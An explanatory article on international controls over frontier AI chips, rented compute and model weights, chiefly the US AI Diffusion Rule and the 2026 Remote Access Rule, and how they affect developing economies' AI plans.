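# International controls on frontier AI compute and model release in developing economies

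## What the controls restrict and why development plans need it

International controls on AI compute (processing power) and model release are the laws and policies a state uses to decide who abroad can buy advanced AI chips, rent computing power from them or use frontier models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The United States has the most extensive controls, chiefly because American companies design the leading chips, and it aims them mainly at China. The controls also affect developing economies, which the World Bank classifies as low- and middle-income countries, because many of their governments have based investment and growth plans on imported chips and foreign models.

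The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set chip quotas for most of the world, but the agency never enforced it. The current rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the Remote Access Rule, has been in force since 19 November 2026. Following an executive order, US officials now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where most people still write "AI".

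### From chip to user

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip, a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. A foundry, often in Taiwan, manufactures the chip, and other firms package it and build it into servers. A data centre houses thousands of these servers and provides power, cooling and fast connections between them. Developers own or rent this capacity to train models and run them for users. In training, they run a model over huge quantities of text and other data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The weights fit into a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. Each question a user types uses more compute.

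A few firms dominate the markets for AI chips and cloud computing. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), Nvidia held 92% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip, in 2023, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold two-thirds of the public cloud market. The compute needed for training has doubled every six months since about 2010, according to the same report. At that pace, a country that stops receiving new chips falls behind quickly, even if it keeps all its old ones.

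A state can intervene in this chain at four points. It can stop the sale of chips. It can restrict whom chip owners may rent compute to (the regulations call such rental remote access). It can restrict the release of weights. If a developer keeps the weights private and serves users over the internet (a hosted model), the state can require the developer to refuse some users.

The control a government keeps after export or release differs for chips, hosted services and published weights. Once a chip has shipped, the exporter's government relies on paperwork and inspections to know where it went. Suppliers can cut off rented compute and hosted models at any time, which is partly why *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, recommends cloud services as an American export. Nobody can recall the published weights of an open-weight model, because copies sit on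 machines in many countries. The AI Diffusion Rule included a control on the weights of advanced models, but the Remote Access Rule removed it, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Dedicated US export controls therefore now apply to chips and rented compute.

### Licences, re-exports and the measurement of chips

An export control is a national law that requires permission, called a licence, before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on the standard officials use to judge applications. Applicants should expect refusal under a presumption of denial, but may win approval under case-by-case review, usually with conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*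 (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay by the law student Shivam Kumar, lists some of the conditions: caps on volume relative to US sales, independent testing of the chips, checks on the customer and a 25% tariff.

BIS regulates exports from the United States, re-exports of controlled items from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user without crossing a border. With re-exports and in-country transfers, the agency is concerned about diversion, the movement of an item to a user or country for which it was not authorised. Because of this risk, the Remote Access Rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting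 requirements. All of these countries are developing economies except Singapore, a high-income hub. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for three wider groups of countries, one of which consists of states under a US arms embargo and includes China.

American regulators use total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips, and how many of them, need a licence. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the operation in bits. Multiplying by length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by counting shorter operations. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second can typically perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 16,000 either way.

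That is very nearly the score of Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, as two calculations show. The Remote Access Rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for compute that a data centre provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which works out to 16,000 TPP each. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes Japan's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer as 6,128 H200 chips with a stated peak of 6.22 million trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is about 1,015 trillion per chip, and multiplying 1,015 by the 16-bit length gives roughly 16,200 TPP. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two chips should have the same score.

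An H100-equivalent is an amount of compute equal to one H100, here 16,000 TPP. The unit is convenient but a little crude, because TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both affect how well a large cluster trains a model.

### How US law reaches third countries

Many controlled chips never enter the United States. A Taiwanese foundry may make a chip that a Malaysian operator buys and later resells to an Indonesian firm. The United States claims authority over such sales through its foreign direct product rule, which treats an item made abroad as controlled if its production relied on specified US technology or software. According to Kumar's Völkerrechtsblog essay, engineers design advanced chips mostly with American software, and foundries manufacture them on machines with American components. These include machines from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only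 maker of lithography machines for the most advanced chips. A foreign company that violates the rule risks being placed on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American suppliers. Few technology companies can do without American software, cloud services and customers, so they comply.

The law would therefore lose most of its force in any country that could buy comparable chips from makers who need no American technology. Lu and Winter-Levy judged in July 2025 that Chinese firms could make only a limited number of advanced chips, which were of lower quality and too few to meet even China's own needs.

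### Where the compute is

The World Bank's breakdowns by income group count servers, supercomputers and data-centre capacity rather than AI chips, so they measure AI compute only indirectly. All of them show capacity concentrated in high-income countries. In June 2025 these countries hosted 86% of the world's 500 leading supercomputers and 97% of their combined capacity. Middle-income countries other than China and India had 1% of the capacity, but 48% of the world's people and 15% of its output. The gap in use is nearly as wide, according to ChatGPT figures in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026).

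| Measure | High-income | Upper-middle-income | Lower-middle-income | Low-income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world colocation data-centre capacity, June 2025 | 77% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% | World Bank |
| Share of US cloud-computing exports received, 2019–23 | 84% | 14% | 2% | almost none | World Bank |
| Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | nearly 25% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% | World Bank |

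The top row counts colocation centres, which rent space to many firms at once, so it largely leaves out the sites that the biggest cloud companies build for themselves. The upper-middle-income column includes China, so the share left for countries such as Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand is smaller than it looks. The cloud figures matter because a country without data centres could in principle import compute as a service. Poorer countries have so far done little of that. France, Germany and the United Kingdom together buy nearly as much from US cloud companies as the whole developing world does.

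Evidence on AI chips themselves is less detailed. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of the graphics processors that public clouds offer. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" with capacity mainly for running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Lu and Winter-Levy, citing data from Oxford University researchers, report that Africa and Latin America had almost no AI computing hubs in 2025.

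Export controls explain only part of this. In low-income countries about a quarter of the population is online, and a modest fixed broadband plan cost 29% of monthly income in 2024. A chip licence changes little where electricity and internet connections are missing. The controls constrain middle-income countries that have the electricity, land and customers and lack only the hardware.

### What access could be worth

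Developing economies are going through their weakest average growth in three decades. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) argues that AI could let them achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. It also estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries.

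These are shares of jobs, and they do not translate directly into growth rates. The Bank expects a much smaller effect on productivity in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay at current levels, and it concedes that definitive evidence of faster growth is hard to find so far. Commercial forecasts make bolder claims about the total gains but project small shares for developing regions. *An Open Door*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites a projection by the consultancy IDC that AI will add $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. CSIS adds that, on current trends, Latin America would receive 3% of the gains, and Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets a combined 8%. Such forecasts rest on assumptions about adoption that nobody can yet check.

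Such numbers are also hard to use against chip controls because they estimate the value of using AI, which takes far less hardware than building it. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits"; he thinks small, low-cost tools adapted to local conditions are enough. The Bank still wants these countries to widen their access to affordable compute, because local developers need it to adapt models to local languages. That need justifies some compute, but it is a much weaker argument for the vast sites that foreign developers want to build.

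### Three kinds of dependence

A country can depend on foreign decisions about AI in quite different ways, and the word "access" tends to hide this.

Some countries host data centres for foreign customers and gain from construction, land, electricity sales, taxes and jobs, much as they would from a port or an export factory. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips in this way. It attributes this to companies from China, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in nearby countries. A hosting industry needs Washington's consent for both its chips and its customers. It is also unclear how much the host country earns. The World Bank finds that the AI supply chain offers developing countries opportunities for growth,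 but that only a few firms capture the value.

Other plans aim to provide domestic compute for national researchers, companies and ministries. For these plans, ownership of the machines matters as well as location. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that "sovereign" capability can mean capacity located in a country, or capacity both located and owned there, and warns that reliance on foreign data centres exposes a state to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference. Few developing economies own much compute. Thailand's TARA scientific supercomputer has 28 Nvidia V100s, chips two generations older than the H100, while Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s. Thai companies have, however, announced private investments. Owners can still depend on US approval. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)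 explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new US authorisation if their owner starts to serve different customers.

Most people in developing economies encounter AI only as users of models built by others. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. These users do not need a local data centre, but a foreign company or government can cut off their access without restricting chips. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama offer some protection, since a country that has downloaded the weights can keep running them on whatever compute it has. This protection may weaken, because the open share of newly released notable models has declined steadily since 2020, by the World Bank's count.

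### Three positions

Defenders of the controls cite security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that large volumes of advanced compute would let adversaries train and run models for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs that US House committee on competition with China, calls remote access a dangerous loophole and says the best American chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Defenders treat evasion as a sign of where new rules are needed. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it wants the same limits on renting chips as on shipping them, so that nobody can avoid the limits on one by doing the other. It also threatens countries that tolerate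 evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

Critics respond that the controls deny poorer countries the chance to develop. Kumar grants that the security interest may be legitimate, but he objects that one state sorts all the others, with no duty to justify its distinctions and no forum where countries can contest them. He argues that this deprives the right to development, which the United Nations declared in 1986, of its substance. His target was the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect in practice, but his argument largely applies to the Remote Access Rule's list of five countries, which the US Commerce Secretary can extend after consulting other US officials. CSIS raises the more practical concern that controls meant for China may also affect developing countries that want to build their own systems, and push them towards Chinese suppliers.

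A third camp would offer access in exchange for safeguards. Lu and Winter-Levy want the United States to help finance and supply data centres and public-sector AI in a few large emerging markets. In return, it would ask for alignment on export controls, security standards for data centres and the removal of Chinese networking hardware from sensitive systems. They argue that both sides would gain and that Washington would keep some leverage, since it could later restrict the cloud services it had supplied. A critic like Kumar would see that leverage as the problem. The offer also has to be credible to the governments receiving it. Lu and Winter-Levy proposed Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria as partners in July 2025, and sixteen months later BIS put Brazil and Indonesia on its list of diversion risks.

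## The AI Diffusion Rule: quotas for most of the world

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. It is the most comprehensive attempt so far to ration compute by country. Earlier American controls on AI chips covered China, other states under a US arms embargo and some other "destinations of concern". The rule, issued as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the licence requirement worldwide. It applied to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold less than a third of an H100's score, and to some weaker chips with high performance for their area. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

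### Three groups of countries

BIS gave the easiest terms to 18 allies, none of them a developing economy: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies from these places could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough compute to train a frontier model. BIS said it had chosen countries whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms would use AI in ways that served common security interests.

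Being a US ally did not guarantee a place on the list. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper, Harithas (2025) notes that Poland and the Baltic states are missing despite their strong support for US security policy. He infers that the United States also wanted partners whose export enforcement resembled its own.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed states. Besides China, Russia and Iran, the list in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* includes Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan, which are among the poorest countries in the world.

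All other countries, well over 100, fell into a middle group. It included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Singapore, Switzerland, Thailand and Yemen. A company's treatment depended on where its ultimate parent was based as well as where the chips were located, so a Brazilian firm with a data centre in France could not use the exception for allies.

### What a middle-group country could buy

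Each middle-group country received the same quota, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Harithas converts this to 49,901 H100-equivalents (the H100's exact score is slightly below 16,000) and puts the cost at roughly $1.25 billion. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its quota and refuse them after that. Applicants had to attach a firm purchase order, and licences generally lapsed after a year, so it would have been hard to reserve quota for chips that nobody had ordered.

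The quota did not adjust for population. India would have had one H100-equivalent for about every 29,000 people, while Bhutan, with under a million inhabitants, would have had one for fewer than 20 people.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the quota. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100-equivalents, in a calendar year if the exporter shipped directly to the owner and notified BIS. That is plenty for a university or a ministry, but thirty buyers in the same country, each ordering the maximum, could have imported in one year what the national quota allowed in three.

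A government could raise its country's quota by up to 100% if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. Companies could avoid the quota by becoming "validated end users", a status BIS gave data-centre owners after a security review. The National version was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, and the Universal version only to companies from the United States and the 18 allies. The table combines the rule's limits with Harithas's conversions.

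| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer outside the embargoed group | About 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer per year |
| Ordinary licence | Buyers in a middle-group country | About 50,000 per country for 2025–27 |
| Ordinary licence with government assurances | The same buyers | Up to about 100,000 per country for 2025–27 |
| National validated end user | Companies from outside the embargoed group | Per company and country: about 100,000 by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 |
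| Universal validated end user | Companies from the United States and the 18 allies | At most 25% of the company's compute outside these countries, and 7% in any one country there |

The ordinary quota was small compared with the plans of the larger middle-group countries. Its 50,000 H100s would need about 70 megawatts, assuming roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling. Harithas counted around 3,000 megawatts of planned data-centre capacity in India and 4,750 in a single proposed AI campus in Brazil. He expected Malaysia to suffer most, followed by India, although India's projects had some protection because of their closer ties to American cloud companies.

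Large projects therefore depended on validated status, which American firms could get more easily. National applicants had to satisfy four US departments, preferably with an assurance from their own government, and show that they were cutting out Chinese suppliers, though many had built their networks with cheap Chinese equipment. While they applied, they would owe interest on their construction loans. Harithas thought that these operators would lease their data halls to American cloud companies, which could install chips at once under Universal status. The host country would keep the construction work and the electricity sales, but a foreign company would own the compute.

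A few middle-group countries stood to gain. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for every advanced chip, so the small-order exception would have made their purchases easier.

### How a fixed quota shrinks

BIS fixed the quota at 790 million TPP, a measure of performance, so it covers fewer chips as chips improve. Dividing 790 million by a chip's TPP gives the number allowed. Harithas did this for Nvidia's next products and for a hypothetical 2027 chip. His results imply the scores in the second column.

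| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips within the national quota | Chips within the small-order exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16,000 | 50,000 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,987 | 742 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,192 | 448 |
| Hypothetical chip of 2027 | 124,000 | 6,373 | 216 |

The first three rows are based on product specifications. For the last, Harithas used an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, performance grows by a factor of about 2.07 in two years, and 13,192 divided by 2.07 is roughly 6,400. He labels the result his own estimate and warns that real improvements could be larger, smaller or later.

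By this measure, the 6,400 chips would do the same work as the 50,000, so the fall in the number of chips is a little misleading on its own. A country's compute would fall only relative to that of other countries, which was growing.

The rule's schedule for National validated end users shows that loss more clearly. BIS set their allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, and scheduled them to rise eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The national quota stayed at 790 million TPP. It started a quarter larger than one validated company's allowance, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth of that allowance.

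### The control on model weights

BIS also created a control on model weights, listed as ECCN 4E091 on the US control list. It covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. Harithas puts GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus at around 10^25, a tenth of that threshold. BIS chose training compute as a proxy for capability because performance generally rises with it and developers set a compute budget before training begins. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

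Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could store the weights of large closed models in allied or middle-group countries if they met security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presumptively deny licences to other companies in the middle group. It also claimed authority over models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules. BIS reasoned that a single theft could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of a model. It did not control smaller closed models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones.

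The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. A company in Lagos could have kept paying to use the strongest American models while their weights stayed on servers in Virginia.

A country that put its whole chip quota into one cluster could have trained a model at the weight threshold. At 40% of their theoretical speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, 50,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The quota would therefore keep countries behind the frontier only if the frontier kept advancing, as BIS expected.

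Published weights were exempt, in line with BIS's usual practice. The agency knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, citing independent safety researchers and the small firms that had built leading translation tools on such models. Developers could also train an open model further without bringing the result under the control, provided the additional training used no more than 2×10^25 operations or 25% of the original training operations, whichever was higher.

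BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal it. Each stronger open release, from any country, would therefore have exempted more closed models. Harithas thought this gave middle-group countries an incentive to publish their models and created an opportunity for China, the leading publisher of open weights.

### The argument over a worldwide licence

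BIS saw an obvious weakness in controls limited to suspect destinations, because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. If every export needed a licence or a documented exception, officials would know where large clusters were and who used them, and could demand security measures in return. BIS thought that even an ally with good export enforcement carried some risk of theft. It also wanted time to study each generation of models before the weights and the largest clusters spread abroad. Harithas adds that, because the United States could not police every reseller, it had a practical reason to reduce the global surplus of chips that might end up in China.

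The AI Diffusion Rule accepted that the full benefits of AI would require large quantities of chips outside the United States, and it cited the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It argued that the quota still let countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

Nvidia opposed the rule from its announcement, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. Nvidia and its rival AMD, which both had sales to lose, argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft also had sales to lose, and its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI.

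In early 2025 China could not have replaced much of the missing supply. Harithas puts Huawei's best AI chip at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest. Of 263 AI models with known hardware, two had used Huawei's chips. By the end of 2025, China was projected to produce 1.8 million of them, and American firms were projected to deploy 14.3 million better chips at home. Harithas did not expect this gap to last forever. He thought middle-group countries were more likely to drift slowly toward building modest AI industries of their own that relied on neither the United States nor China.

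The European Commission argued that EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits because EU countries offered the United States an economic opportunity and posed no security risk. Only ten of the 27 members were on the list of allies, so the rule treated parts of a single market differently. ABC News reported strong opposition from countries in the lower groups. Harithas predicted that governments such as India's would accept the rule in public and resent it in private.

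Defenders of the rule often argued that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI and so would hardly notice the limits. Harithas replied that countries would object to being forbidden to compete even if they had no chance of winning. The rule also made it hard to plan data centres, which take many years to repay their cost, because BIS set no quotas beyond 2027 and promised only to review them annually. A government that accepted 50,000 chips as enough for its present needs would still not have known how many it could buy in 2028.

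### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule remained legally in force, though most of the press reported that it had been rescinded. Exporters were relying on a press release to ignore it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding it. GAO also decided that a blanket promise not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

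In practice the older controls continued. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), these required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed state wherever they operated. BIS had also warned cloud providers that training a very large model for certain foreign-owned customers would probably lead to an illegal export of the weights, which had discouraged them from renting compute to Chinese developers. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* argued that this warning would disappear along with the weight control, ECCN 4E091, because it had no other legal basis.

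BIS sent a draft replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it by 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relays Reuters, the draft would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips. Buyers for medium-sized installations would have had to obtain prior authorisation, disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, and its government would have had to give security assurances.

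By Harithas's conversion, 200,000 GB300s equal about 760,000 H100s, roughly fifteen times the old national quota. The draft would have allowed far larger clusters than the Diffusion Rule, but in exchange for investment in the United States. It was reportedly modelled on licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which required the two countries to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. States with large oil funds can afford that. It would be much harder for a developing economy that borrows abroad to build its data centres, although few had projects big enough to reach the threshold. An American official told Reuters that the proposal never got beyond an early draft, so it is weak evidence of settled policy.

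The Remote Access Rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this statement as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the worldwide licensing framework is no longer in effect.

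### Lessons from a rule that never operated

The Diffusion Rule formally remained in the regulations for 22 months, and the government set up at least part of the system for administering it. *New BIS License Type C75*, an undated notice to exporters, announced a code for small-order shipments in the US export filing system. But no country ever reached its quota, so nobody knows whether BIS could have kept an accurate count, whether buyers would have split their orders to stay under 1,700 chips, or whether fewer chips would have reached China. There is also no evidence that quotas led any country to turn to Huawei. Harithas's ranking of the countries that would lose out was a forecast based on investment plans announced by February 2025. It can't be tested against what those countries built afterwards, because they built without quotas.

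BIS showed that a regulator can define a national compute limit in a few lines, with a unit, a period and a method of counting. But it had to guess three years ahead when hardware performance doubles in less than two, and the national quota it chose soon looked small next to its own schedule for companies.

The rule's political failure is harder to interpret because a new administration took office a week after the rule took effect, while chipmakers, cloud companies and allied governments were all complaining about it. One cannot tell from this single case which of these factors mattered most, or whether a quota confined to fewer countries would have survived. The episode does show that foreign governments could not rely much on the terms. A government that had agreed in early 2025 to tighten its export enforcement in exchange for a doubled quota would have found by May that the quota no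 longer mattered.

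## The November 2026 rule on chips and rented computing power

The Remote Access Rule is an interim final rule, so it bound companies as soon as BIS published it, although the public could still comment for two months. BIS had previously controlled AI chips mainly based on where they were sent and where the buyer was headquartered. The new rule also makes a licence depend on who uses the chips once they are running. Separately, it requires licences for chips sent to five countries because of the risk of diversion, and it keeps easier terms for the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

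### A worldwide limit on rented compute

The limit on rented compute covers data centres everywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip, or a server containing one, if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre that supplies, or will supply, more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a state under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

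The National Law Review counts 22 states under such an embargo. China is the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Lebanon, Nicaragua and the Central African Republic, among others. A Cambodian bank that rents compute abroad is therefore in the same legal position as a Chinese AI developer, though few companies in the poorer embargoed states could afford 12 million TPP.

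The National Law Review, not BIS, converted the threshold into chips, using an H100 score of 15,832 TPP. At that score, a data centre can rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold, at 11,984,824 TPP. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656 TPP.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
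| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Press reports gave different figures for the same threshold because they counted different chips. TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 chips refers to the H100, while the 330 in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* matches the newer B200. The table's conversions for the latest chips are approximate. Harithas's figures for the Diffusion Rule, for example, imply about 60,000 TPP for the B300's generation, a tenth more than the score in the table.

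This is a small amount of compute by industry standards. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 758 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts, whereas BIS told exporters in its May 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, Harithas's estimate for GPT-4. They would take more than ten years to reach 10^26, the level at which BIS once planned to control model weights. The threshold therefore covers customers who only want to adapt or run models, as well as those training new ones. That fits BIS's stated purpose, which includes both training and running models, but it also brings many ordinary commercial contracts under the rule.

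### Two data centres that cross the line together

An operator might try to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites, so BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers", even if the only link between them is digital. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a company has 3,000 H100s in Kenya and 2,000 in South Africa. A Chinese developer rents 400 chips at the first site and 380 at the second:

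- Kenya: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP
- South Africa: 380 × 15,832 = 6,016,160 TPP
- Together: 12,348,960 TPP

If the company runs the sites separately, each supplies about half the threshold and neither needs a licence under this control. If it runs them as one pool, together they cross the threshold and need a licence. The 4,220 chips that serve other customers don't count towards the total.

The rule could still affect those other customers. The licence requirement applies to chips destined for a data centre over the threshold, so on a plain reading it would cover a new server for the Kenyan site even if a local hospital would use it. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

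How to count several small tenants is less clear. WilmerHale describes adding up all the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which would put ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each over the threshold. Katten's summary refers to compute for a single restricted company. BIS's introduction to the rule uses both the singular and the plural.

### The knowledge test and customer checks

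A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, but US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable. Before it ships, a supplier should obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in Macau or the embargoed states own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use until the supplier resolves the doubt. According to the National Law Review, BIS asks about ownership and control so that Chinese companies cannot escape the limit by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

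The checks also have to cover what customers do with the compute. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts compute that a customer from an unrestricted country rents if the customer trains, helps to train or provides models for a Chinese firm. An Indian start-up that rented 800 H100s in Thailand to build a model for a client in Shanghai could bring the data centre within the rule, even if neither had a Chinese owner.

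These duties continue after delivery. BIS treats a switch from a permitted to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, which needs its own authorisation even if the chip doesn't move. Whoever holds the chip is responsible, even if they had no part in importing it. Suppliers must warn recipients about this when they ship without a licence. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that specified exports to certain customers or countries need a licence.

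These checks may burden a small data-centre company in a developing economy more than the threshold does. The company must be able to show its suppliers who ultimately owns its customers, even if it has no Chinese business. A large cloud company probably has staff for this work, but a local operator with a few hundred chips may not. If the operator cannot produce the records, its supplier must treat the order as suspect.

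### Existing contracts and recommender systems

BIS gave data centres already supplying significant compute to restricted companies 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Counting from 19 November, the period ends on 17 February 2027. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which presumably means it would have difficulty buying more chips.

Lawyers find this provision hard to apply. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which prohibition these licences would lift. It also notes that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, though the word seems to mean the 12 million threshold. Operators must obtain a licence by the deadline, so one that applied promptly could still miss it if officials were slow. Legal 500 lists what happens to such applicants among the questions BIS has left open.

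Data centres may supply compute for commercial recommender systems without a licence, because BIS considers these systems a lesser threat to national security. BIS defines them as tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as software that picks the next item in a shopping app or social media feed. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to rank its products, but would lose the exception if it also used them to write the product descriptions. An inspector would see the same chips in both cases, so the exception relies heavily on what customers declare.

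### Licences for chips sent to five countries

BIS also requires a licence for the chips themselves, whatever their use, when they are destined for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to Legal 500, this requirement covers about 45 countries, up from about 40. Most licence exceptions are unavailable, and BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, which would have covered a typical university's purchase.

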